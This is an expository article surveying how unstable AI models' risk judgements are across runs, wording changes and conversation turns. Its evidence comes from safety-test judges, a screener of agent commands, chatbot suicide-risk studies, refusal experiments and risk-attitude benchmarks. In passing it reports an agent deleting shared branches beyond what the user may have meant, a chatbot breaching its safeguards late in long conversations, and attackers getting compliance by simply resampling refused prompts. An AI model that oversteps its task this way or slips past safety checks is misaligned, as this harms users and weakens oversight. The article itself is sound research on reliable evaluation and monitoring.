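# Instability of language-model risk judgements across runs and turns, and its effects on evaluating and controlling agents

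## What is a model's risk judgement, and when does it count as stable?

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. A risk judgement is a model's assessment of how likely or severe some harm is. It can be a numerical score, a level such as "low" or "high", or a yes/no flag. Other software usually reads the judgement and acts on it, often without a person checking it first. Roughly, a risk judgement is stable if it changes when, and only when, something relevant has changed.

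One use of models' risk judgements is grading safety tests. The AI company Anthropic built Petri, an open-source testing tool, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model acts as judge. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, explains in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, that the judge reads the finished conversation and scores behaviours such as "concerning" from 1 to 10, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

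Another example is the screening of an agent's actions. An agent is a model that acts through software tools instead of only replying. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a command that could do real damage, a separate model answers yes (block) or no (allow). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. This kind of screening became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

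Chatbots also need to judge risk when deciding how to reply to a user in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicidal or violent intent, and then to de-escalate, refuse to give harmful details or steer towards something safer. The judgement can affect more than the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify after its automated systems and trained reviewers detect serious cause for concern.

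These judgements do not all measure the same quantity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an old engineering formula that defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1. A 40% chance of a low-severity violation and a 10% chance of a high-severity one therefore both score 0.10, although most people would want to know which of the two they faced.

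### The running example

An agent manages a company's rented cloud storage and computing. Over several messages, a user asks it to delete a folder that other programs may still be using. At each turn (one message and its reply), a model scores the chance that the deletion would cause serious loss, from 0 to 1. Because every score concerns the same severity of harm, only the probability can vary. The agent proceeds if the score is below a threshold of 0.60 and otherwise asks for confirmation first.

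Suppose someone takes the conversation as it stands at one turn and scores it many times. Each complete pass of the model over that unchanged input is a run. In this made-up example, the scores average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average is close to the decision threshold, where instability matters.

### The estimate and the attitude

The 0.55 is an estimate of risk, while the 0.60 expresses an attitude to risk, namely how much the operator will accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on every probability and value. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at about 50%. Nate takes the chance, and Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant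 because she is less willing to accept risk.

Nate's position agrees with standard decision theory, which ranks options by expected utility, the average value of their outcomes weighted by probability. If asking for confirmation lowers utility by *c* and prevents a loss of *L*, asking is worth it whenever the probability of loss is at least *c*/*L*. A threshold of 0.60 therefore suits an operator for whom one question is 60% as bad as the loss. That would be unusual if the loss is serious, and a cautious operator would set the threshold lower still. However, the example only requires the score and threshold to be close together.

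When ordinary software applies the threshold to a model's risk estimate, only the estimate can vary. With a yes/no flag, the model's attitude to risk can vary too, because the model has to supply both in one answer. Anthropic's screening of commands shows how far instructions can shift that answer. The first stage is instructed to err towards blocking. When it flags a command, a second stage gets the same input with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous commands that got through from 6.6% to 17%, on a small set of 52 real cases. Some of that shift presumably comes from the reasoning and not from a change in caution, so it is an imprecise measure of attitude to risk.

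Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner attempt in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models a drone flight task, a hospital triage task and an investment task. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its choices into five steps from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve from rating to choice and used the area under it to measure the model's risk attitude. Five of the models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

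Their results also suggest that the two parts can vary independently. In the triage task, Grok 4 made different decisions at similar ratings, and only 66% of its choices fell in the most common category for their rating band. In the drone task, Qwen3-Max's ratings varied widely, but all its choices within each rating band fell in one category. This second result is weaker evidence because the model rated the danger only after the flight, so the ratings cannot have guided the flying.

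### Where the randomness enters

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a score such as 0.55 may take several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a procedure called decoding picks one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that this is sampling from a distribution, so the same input can yield different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Decoding raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. If a score of 0.5 has a probability of 60% and a score of 0.6 has 40%, temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and temperature 2 changes them to about 55% and 45%. At temperature 0, decoding always picks the more likely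 token. If the model writes out its reasons before the score, one different word early on changes the text that every later token depends on. Yorke (2026) found in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that verdicts still changed between identical runs at temperature 0, even though that setting should remove the variation.

### Noise, bias, rewording and drift

In a blog post about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work, Collins explains noise and bias with a bathroom scale. A scale that always shows four kilograms too many is biased, and one that shows a different weight at every weighing is noisy. Suppose the true chance of loss from deleting the folder is 0.80. A model that returns 0.55 on every run is biased but not noisy, and it allows the deletion every time.

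*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed with themselves across runs more closely than they agreed with clinicians. Four models and a group of clinicians used the same rubric to grade 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, five runs of the same model agreed at 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the model. Agreement between a model and the clinicians' consensus was only 0.77 to 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more repeatable than GPT-5.2 (0.97 against 0.93) but caught fewer of the chatbot behaviours that the clinicians put in the most harmful category (77.4% against 84.9%). The clinicians agreed with one another at only 0.77, so part of the gap between models and clinicians probably comes from noise in the clinicians'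 grades rather than from model error.

A judgement can also be repeatable because it ignores the input. Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, tested a model as a monitor of drone images. They checked separately that its scores repeated and that they responded when the picture got worse. A risk scorer that returned 0.55 for every request, from opening a file to wiping a database, would pass the first kind of check but fail the second.

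A check for bias does not reveal noise either. Yorke studied an LLM judge (a large language model that grades or classifies text) that picked the better of two answers. About a fifth of the outcomes changed on a second run, but the changes favoured each side in similar numbers, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) has a strict definition of what counts as repeating a measurement. Its *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. For a language model, this means the same model version, the same prompt character for character, and the same decoding settings. The short period matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. One of Yorke's comparisons, between May and August 2026, may include such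 a change.

Rewording the prompt breaks these conditions. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness to rewording as a separate property, and give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as a pair that an agent ought to handle alike. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) likewise distinguishes rerun noise, sensitivity to wording, and disagreement between different judge models. Scoring five wordings once each mixes wording effects with noise. To remove the noise, Yorke reruns every version unchanged and subtracts the share of outcomes that change. New judging criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, but unchanged reruns of the two versions changed about 20% on average, which leaves 6.7 percentage points attributable to the criteria.

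Within a conversation, the input changes at every turn, and often the score should change too. OpenAI notes that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how likely the new evidence is if the harm is coming divided by how likely it is if not. Suppose the user mentions that a nightly job wrote to the folder yesterday, and that this is three times as likely if deletion would cause serious loss as if it would not. A score of 0.55 (odds of 1.22) should then rise to about 0.79 (odds of 3.67), which is a justified update. If the user merely says "thanks, go ahead when you can", the ratio is close to 1 and the score should stay where it was. A change that the evidence doesn't justify is drift. OpenAI has acknowledged what looks like an example, in which ChatGPT may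 correctly offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaches its own safeguards.

A single conversation is rarely enough to show whether a score has drifted. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the scores at two turns has a standard deviation of 0.14 even when the underlying judgement has not changed. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 could easily be noise, and distinguishing drift from noise requires repeated runs at both turns.

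### The measures

Suppose the model scores five requests to the cloud agent, twice each, under identical conditions.

| Request | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Outcome, run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log file | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | proceed / proceed |
| Rename a test folder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 | proceed / proceed |
| Delete the folder that may be in use | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.10 | proceed / ask |
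| Revoke a shared access key | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.07 | ask / ask |
| Wipe the customer database | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | ask / ask |

**Standard deviation** is the typical distance of a run's score from the mean across runs. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. Some researchers, including Sun and colleagues, then divide the result by the mean, which makes the same standard deviation look larger when scores are low. For example, 0.10 is 18% of a mean of 0.55 but 50% of a mean of 0.20.

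**Test-retest disagreement** is the share of items whose outcome changes when the same set-up runs again. Here the outcome changes for one request in five, so the disagreement is 20%. Yagubyan's flip rate is a different measure, the share of runs that differ from an item's majority answer. If 10% of runs differ from the majority on a yes/no question, two fresh runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90).

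**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected agreement. In the table, the runs agree on 80% of requests. Run 1 outputs "ask" for two requests in five and run 2 for three in five, so the agreement expected by chance is 48%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.52, or about 0.62. The correction matters most when flags are rare. If two runs each flag 5 actions out of 100 and never flag the same one, they still agree on 90 of the 100, but kappa is slightly below zero.

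**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the variance between scenarios divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between runs of the same scenario. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) The five means in the table have a variance of 0.133, and the variance between runs of the same scenario averages 0.004, so the ICC is 0.97. Mustahsan and colleagues count an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.50 as poor.

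The table therefore has an excellent ICC even though one decision in five flips. The same thing happens with real data. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.992 for a DeepSeek model grading written answers, although its repeated runs gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time. That ICC is for scores averaged over several runs, so it overstates the reliability of a single run.

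The ICC also depends on which scenarios are in the test. In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scenarios range from trivial to disastrous, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between them, the ICC is 0.90. If they are all borderline requests, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between them, the ICC drops to 0.50, even though the model is just as repeatable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a related problem in comparing versions of an agent. Pooling raw scores from different tasks counts differences between tasks as differences between versions, which pushes the pooled ICC above the ICC for any single task. Subtracting each task's average before pooling corrects this.

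## How much do risk judgements change when the input stays the same?

Some models give almost the same judgement every time, while others change their answer on a large share of cases. How often judgements change depends on the model, the task and, to a surprising degree, how researchers count a change. Much of the early evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already use numerical risk scores and can compare a model's scores with them.

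### GPT-4 on chest pain and disaster triage

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) generated three sets of 10,000 simulated patients and had GPT-4 score every patient in five separate chat sessions. The first set described patients by the seven yes/no items of the TIMI score, a checklist that gives one point for each warning sign, such as being 65 or older. The second used the five items of the HEART score, a similar tool. The third gave 44 facts from each patient's history and physical examination, with no established score to follow.

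GPT-4's score differed from the TIMI score in 45% of cases and from the HEART score in 48%. These percentages measure disagreement with the checklists, so they combine bias with noise. The correlations between sessions are better evidence about noise, and they were fairly high, at 0.82 to 0.96 for the TIMI patients and 0.87 to 0.98 for the HEART patients.

The sessions differed because GPT-4 chose new weights for the items each time. Recent aspirin use, which is worth one point in TIMI, added 0.35 points in three sessions, added 0.70 in another, and subtracted 0.35 in the fifth. A patient with repeated severe chest pain, changes on the heart tracing, and a blood marker of heart damage has a TIMI score of 3. GPT-4's weights from the five sessions give the same patient scores of 3.50, 2.45, 2.45, 4.20 and 2.10, so the highest is double the lowest.

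Each session used one set of weights for all its patients, so the 10,000 patients provide only five independent judgements per test. Five is a small sample for estimating how much a model varies.

Scores varied more when GPT-4 had no checklist to imitate. In the third set, patients whose scores averaged 4 out of 10 received anything from 2 to 9 in individual sessions. GPT-4 also named each patient's most likely diagnosis, and the researchers sorted these diagnoses into five categories, such as cardiovascular and pulmonary. The category was the same in all five sessions for only 5% of patients. It was the same in at least three sessions for 56%, but picking categories at random would achieve that for about 29%.

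The spread was widest for patients at medium risk. At a TIMI score of 3, GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80, compared with 0.45 at a score of 1 and 0.46 at a score of 6. This is partly arithmetic, because whatever the weights are, a patient with no warning signs gets 0 and a patient with all seven gets 7, so the weights matter most in between. The spread at each level also includes differences between patients who reached the same TIMI score through different warning signs, so it overstates the noise.

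Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, designed their test to separate variation between identical runs from the effect of prompt wording. They borrowed a method from industrial quality control, in which several people repeatedly measure the same parts with the same gauge, and treated GPT-4 as the gauge. Five doctors wrote a total of nine prompts, each asking for a code under START, a flowchart for sorting disaster casualties. The codes are red (treat immediately), yellow (treatment can wait), green (the patient can walk) and black (the patient is unlikely to survive). GPT-4 coded each of 391 simulated patients ten times with each prompt.

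A simple flowchart can determine the right code, yet only 49.3% of the prompt-patient combinations got the same code all ten times. In another 41.5%, the codes covered two neighbouring levels. In 2.8%, or 99 combinations, they ranged from red to black.

Differences between patients accounted for about 81% of the total variation, noise between runs of the same prompt for 14%, and changes to the prompt's wording for 4.2%. Like the intraclass correlation, these shares depend on the mix of patients.

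Repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. The most repeatable of the nine prompts produced the correct code 54.4% of the time, while a slightly less repeatable one did so 72.0% of the time. But repeatability and accuracy don't simply trade off, since the least repeatable prompt was also the least accurate, at 46.7%.

### Later models in medicine

More recent clinical tests have found higher agreement. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 patient questions about breathing problems, twice each in separate conversations (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Doctors who did not know which model had written the answers judged whether the two replies would lead a patient to do the same thing, regardless of wording.

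By that standard, ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Major triage inconsistencies occurred on 1.3% of questions for ChatGPT, 3.3% for Gemini and 5.3% for Grok. In these cases, the two replies differed by at least two of five urgency levels, or one recommended emergency assessment and the other home or routine care.

The difference between 94.0% and the 49.3% for GPT-4 doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away, because the two studies measured agreement differently. Xiao and colleagues compared two runs, while Franc and colleagues required ten runs to match. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the minority answer to a yes/no question, two runs agree 82% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35% of the time. The tasks also differ, and a doctor looking for the same practical advice accepts more variation than a program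 comparing colour codes.

The respiratory study also has a weakness as a measure of noise. The researchers used the chatbots' public websites, where they could not see or fix the exact model version or decoding settings, and they ran the two rounds about ten days apart. Some of the differences may therefore come from changes the providers made between rounds, so Xiao and colleagues do not attribute the differences to randomness alone.

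The overall results hardly changed between the rounds. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88.0% of questions in the first round and 86.7% in the second, and the other two models' rates changed by 2 percentage points or less. As with the judge that Yorke studied, individual outcomes can change even when the total is steady. This matters to a patient, who gets one answer rather than an average over 150 questions.

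A smaller benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, used similar categories on 30 repeated pairs per model. ChatGPT was consistent on 90.0% of pairs, with one major triage inconsistency; Gemini on 83.3%, with two; and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on 73.3%, with four. The ranking is tentative with so few pairs, but Doubao's rate of major inconsistencies would be serious if it were the same in actual use.

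Other studies found models' ratings to be highly repeatable. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, models rated how appropriate 48 replies to a suicidal person were. Repeated ratings correlated at 0.99 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o's ratings were still consistently biased, as it rated 40 of the 48 replies more favourably than expert suicidologists did.

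In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a model rated suicide risk in 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline. With no examples in the prompt and the temperature at 0, its repeated ratings agreed completely for high and very high risk (an alpha of 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between human raters was 0.63 and 0.76 on the same two levels. The comparison favours the model, because the researchers had set decoding to remove randomness, while the human figures reflect differences of opinion between people.

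### Refusals of harmful requests

A chatbot that refuses a request has in effect made a yes/no risk judgement, although the refusal also depends on how much risk the model will accept. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether models refuse consistently when given the same prompt repeatedly. Four small open models each responded to 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random number generator) at each temperature. A larger model then classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

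Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different decisions across the 20 settings, which varied both temperature and seed. To isolate the effect of the seed, the next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the decision changed across five seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
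| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |

Higher temperatures made decisions less stable, but decisions still flipped on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0.

Stability depended more on the type of request than on the model. Larsen measured a prompt's stability as the share of its 20 responses that fell in the most common category. Requests for copyrighted material averaged 0.57, and 46% of the responses to them complied fully. Requests about self-harm averaged 0.99, although there were only 15 of them. This may be because safety training gives models a clear rule about self-harm and a vague one about copyright.

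Some of the flips come from the judge model rather than the model under test. When Larsen kept only responses that two judges had classified the same way, the share of prompts with a flip fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so judge noise explains at most about a third of the total. Treating partial help as a separate category also inflates the count, because many responses moved between refusal and partial help. The share of prompts with a flip is 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal and 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

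Even so, a single response matched the majority of the 20 responses on 92.4% of prompts. Responses were stable on most prompts but flipped often on a minority. Where a model complied at least once, the median number of attempts an attacker would expect to need was two.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each on four models, including GPT-4o, at temperature 0. Every model failed at least once on more prompts than in a test with three runs per prompt. Part of this increase is inevitable, because a model that fails on a prompt 2% of the time has a 6% chance of failing at least once in three runs and an 87% chance in 100 runs.

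Gemma 3N E4B produced harmful output in 5.4% of runs, compared with 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. These rates include prompts that led to harmful output in every run, so they measure how often a model fails and only indirectly how unstable it is.

Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and three of the four models Broadwater tested were also small open models. The flip rates in both studies may not apply to the much larger models that companies now use to screen messages and actions.

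### Repeated ratings of danger

Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring risk scores directly. They ran six models 30 times under each of three fixed conditions (low, moderate and high risk) in their drone, triage and investment tasks, clearing the model's memory between runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the 0–100 danger rating as a percentage of its mean, averaged over the three conditions.

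| Model | Drone flight | Hospital triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 | 7.6 | 1.5 |

Most of the ratings form tight clusters. Averaged over the tasks, the standard deviation is 0.2% of the mean score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.1% for GPT-5.2 and 16.1% for Grok 4. If those percentages applied to the cloud agent's average score of 0.55, the standard deviations would be about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.09. The standard deviation of 0.10 in the running example is therefore realistic for a noisy model but too high for a steady one.

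Some of the spread behind Qwen3-Max's 51.6% in the drone task probably reflects how the flights went. The danger ratings came after the flight and drew on a record of the model's own moves, which could differ between runs even when the starting conditions were the same. In the other two tasks, Qwen3-Max was about as steady as the rest. Grok 4 is the more convincing exception because it was noisier than every other model in those tasks too.

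Gemini 3 Pro, like Grok 4, made different decisions at similar ratings. Its ratings varied by only 8.9% in the investment task, but just 70% of its choices fell in the most common category for their rating band. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share was 99% or 100% in all three tasks.

### Are newer models steadier?

We can't answer this from the studies above, because their tasks changed along with the models. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave one task to several generations of models. Each model chose between a sure amount of tokens (here an imaginary currency) and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and nothing otherwise. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers presented each offer 50 times at temperature 1.

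A model usually takes the gamble when the sure amount is low and refuses it when the sure amount is high. The sure amount at which it is indifferent is its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion. Because the offers rise in whole tokens, a model that always takes the higher average payoff switches between 9 and 10, and its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

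Mikaelson and colleagues measured stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a lower number means a steadier model. They tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. The standard deviation fell with each new generation for every size, except from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 mini. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones of the same generation.

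Stability varied more among the latest models from different companies. The standard deviation was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, with a standard deviation about nine times the next highest, though the paper's text mistakenly describes it as the most stable. Even so, its standard deviation was less than a third of the gap between one offer and the next.

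Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the trend arises because newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and pick the option with the higher average. The calculation has one right answer, so a model that relies on it will give the same answer every time. The full-size GPT models fit this explanation, because their certainty equivalents moved closer to 9.5 over time: GPT-4.1 had one of 7.57, GPT-5.1 reached 9.29, and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. Older models also came closer to 9.5 when the prompt showed all eleven offers together or asked for reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

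Their realistic scenarios suggest that any clear rule can have the same effect. In some scenarios, the bad outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as a bridge closure. Models were cautious there, and small changes to the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In others, the prompt left it unclear whether the model should maximise a quantity or hold back, and similar changes moved the certainty equivalents by 0.15 to 0.24. These shifts came from rewording, but the researchers' explanation would also apply to repeated runs, because a model without a settled rule has to weigh the competing considerations afresh each time.

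That explanation limits what we can infer about risk scores from the trend. The gamble's probabilities are given, so the model doesn't have to estimate them, and the experiment measures only its attitude to risk. The cloud agent has no formula for the chance that another program still needs a folder. Newer models may well estimate such chances more consistently, but their consistency on a coin flip is weak evidence that they do.

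Not every new model fits the trend, either. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Even on gambles with no story attached, it refused up to 33% of calls under some conditions, while Opus 5 refused none. On a task about an AI system's autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% when the sure option came first.

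### Steady judgements that are wrong

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models that give consistent answers also describe risk accurately. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as forecasts of floods, cancer or other events. For each list, the model chose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose a phrase to describe how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every test ten times at each of ten temperatures.

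GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent on both the likelihood and uncertainty questions. Its calibration score was 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Models tended to use phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the forecasts were close together or widely spread.

The calibration score here measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for larger numbers, with points deducted if the model never uses some of the phrases. It does not measure how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, which is the usual meaning of calibration. The size of the shortfall also depends on how uncertainty is defined. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

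Calibration did not improve when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the summary figures directly, instead of leaving them to work out the statistics from a raw list. The models therefore seem to have trouble matching a known number to a suitable phrase.

Raising the temperature made most models less consistent but slightly better calibrated, because they used more of the available phrases. Lowering the temperature to get steadier judgements may therefore make them slightly less well calibrated. GPT-5.4 was unaffected.

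### Where the variation gathers

Across these studies, judgements change most in the middle of the scale and near the boundaries between categories. Two effects contribute to this, and either can occur without the other.

A small change in the score changes the decision only when the score is near a threshold. Suppose the cloud agent's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. A request that averages 0.55 will cross the 0.60 threshold on about 31% of runs, while one that averages 0.25 will cross it about once in 4,300 runs.

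In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a grading criterion, repeating the estimate five times for each answer. In one data set, only 4% to 36% of answers got the same probability every time, depending on the format of the question. Verdicts changed for only about 3% of answers, all of which had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

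The noise itself can also be larger in the middle of the scale. In the chest-pain study, the scores based on 44 facts had a standard deviation of about 2.0 when they averaged 6 out of 10, compared with 0.9 at an average of 1 and 0.7 at an average of 10. Part of this difference comes from the scale's fixed ends, because five scores can average close to 10 only if all of them are high. Some borderline cases are also harder to judge, and a model may weigh the considerations differently on each run.

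*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an experiment in which McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. The review found that chatbots matched clinicians' judgements well at these extremes and poorly in between.

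*Beyond Simulations* reports results for newer models on the same 30 questions. In the second-highest risk band, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.2 56% and GPT-5.1 79%. In the highest band, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. These averages don't show whether a model's response to the same question changes, because a model could average 34% by always answering some questions directly and never answering others directly. GPT-5.1 did change its response to one question in the highest band, which it answered directly 81% of the time.

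Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually between the gamble and the sure amount, sometimes giving mixed answers over a range of offers near their certainty equivalents. Most of the other models switched abruptly. An abrupt switch confines the unstable answers to a very narrow range of offers, which may be why so many recent models look almost perfectly stable on this task.

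Human raters also agree less in the middle of the scale. In the study of helpline transcripts, their agreement was 0.91 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. Careful experts would probably also disagree on some of the cases where models' answers vary, and in those cases a perfectly repeatable answer would hide real uncertainty.

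## Why do repeated runs differ, and does fixed decoding stop it?

A model's risk judgement can change between runs because decoding picks tokens at random, the written reasoning differs, the question is vague, or the provider has changed the model. The usual remedy is fixed decoding, which uses settings, such as temperature 0, that should make the output repeat. Fixed decoding reduces the variation, often without eliminating it, and is no longer available on several of the newest models.

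### Sampling

Suppose the cloud agent's model is scoring the request to delete the folder and has already written "0." as the start of its score. The next token will be 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Written as a formula, the temperature adjustment described earlier changes each probability *p*ᵢ, at a temperature of *T*, to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum covers all the tokens that could come next. The table shows the result at four temperatures.

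| Temperature | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 19% | 33% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Lowering the temperature reduces the spread of scores, but it also raises the mean, because it favours the most likely score. This makes the agent more cautious. With its threshold of 0.60, it asks for confirmation on 47% of runs at temperature 2, 60% at temperature 1, and every run at temperature 0.

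*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested how temperature affects a judge's scores by having it score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's score was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended order. This is reassuring for ranking responses, but an agent that compares a single score with a fixed threshold is still affected by the noise in that score.

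Overall results can hide this effect. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade agents' use of tools, one judge's overall result moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Changing the prompt's structure moved results by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and agent. The paper treats 0.6 points as an upper bound on run-to-run variation, but that bound holds only for the total over 3,771 records. Many individual verdicts could have changed in both directions and cancelled out, as they did for the judge Yorke studied.

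### Written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a randomly sampled word early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and a different score. In one run, the cloud agent's model might start with the nightly job that writes to the folder and conclude that deletion is dangerous. In another, it might start with the user's apparent ownership of the folder and conclude that deletion is probably fine.

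*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were especially common at the points where models were least certain which token to write next. Reasoning could plausibly branch at these points, but showing that it does requires restarting it from a chosen point and seeing where it goes.

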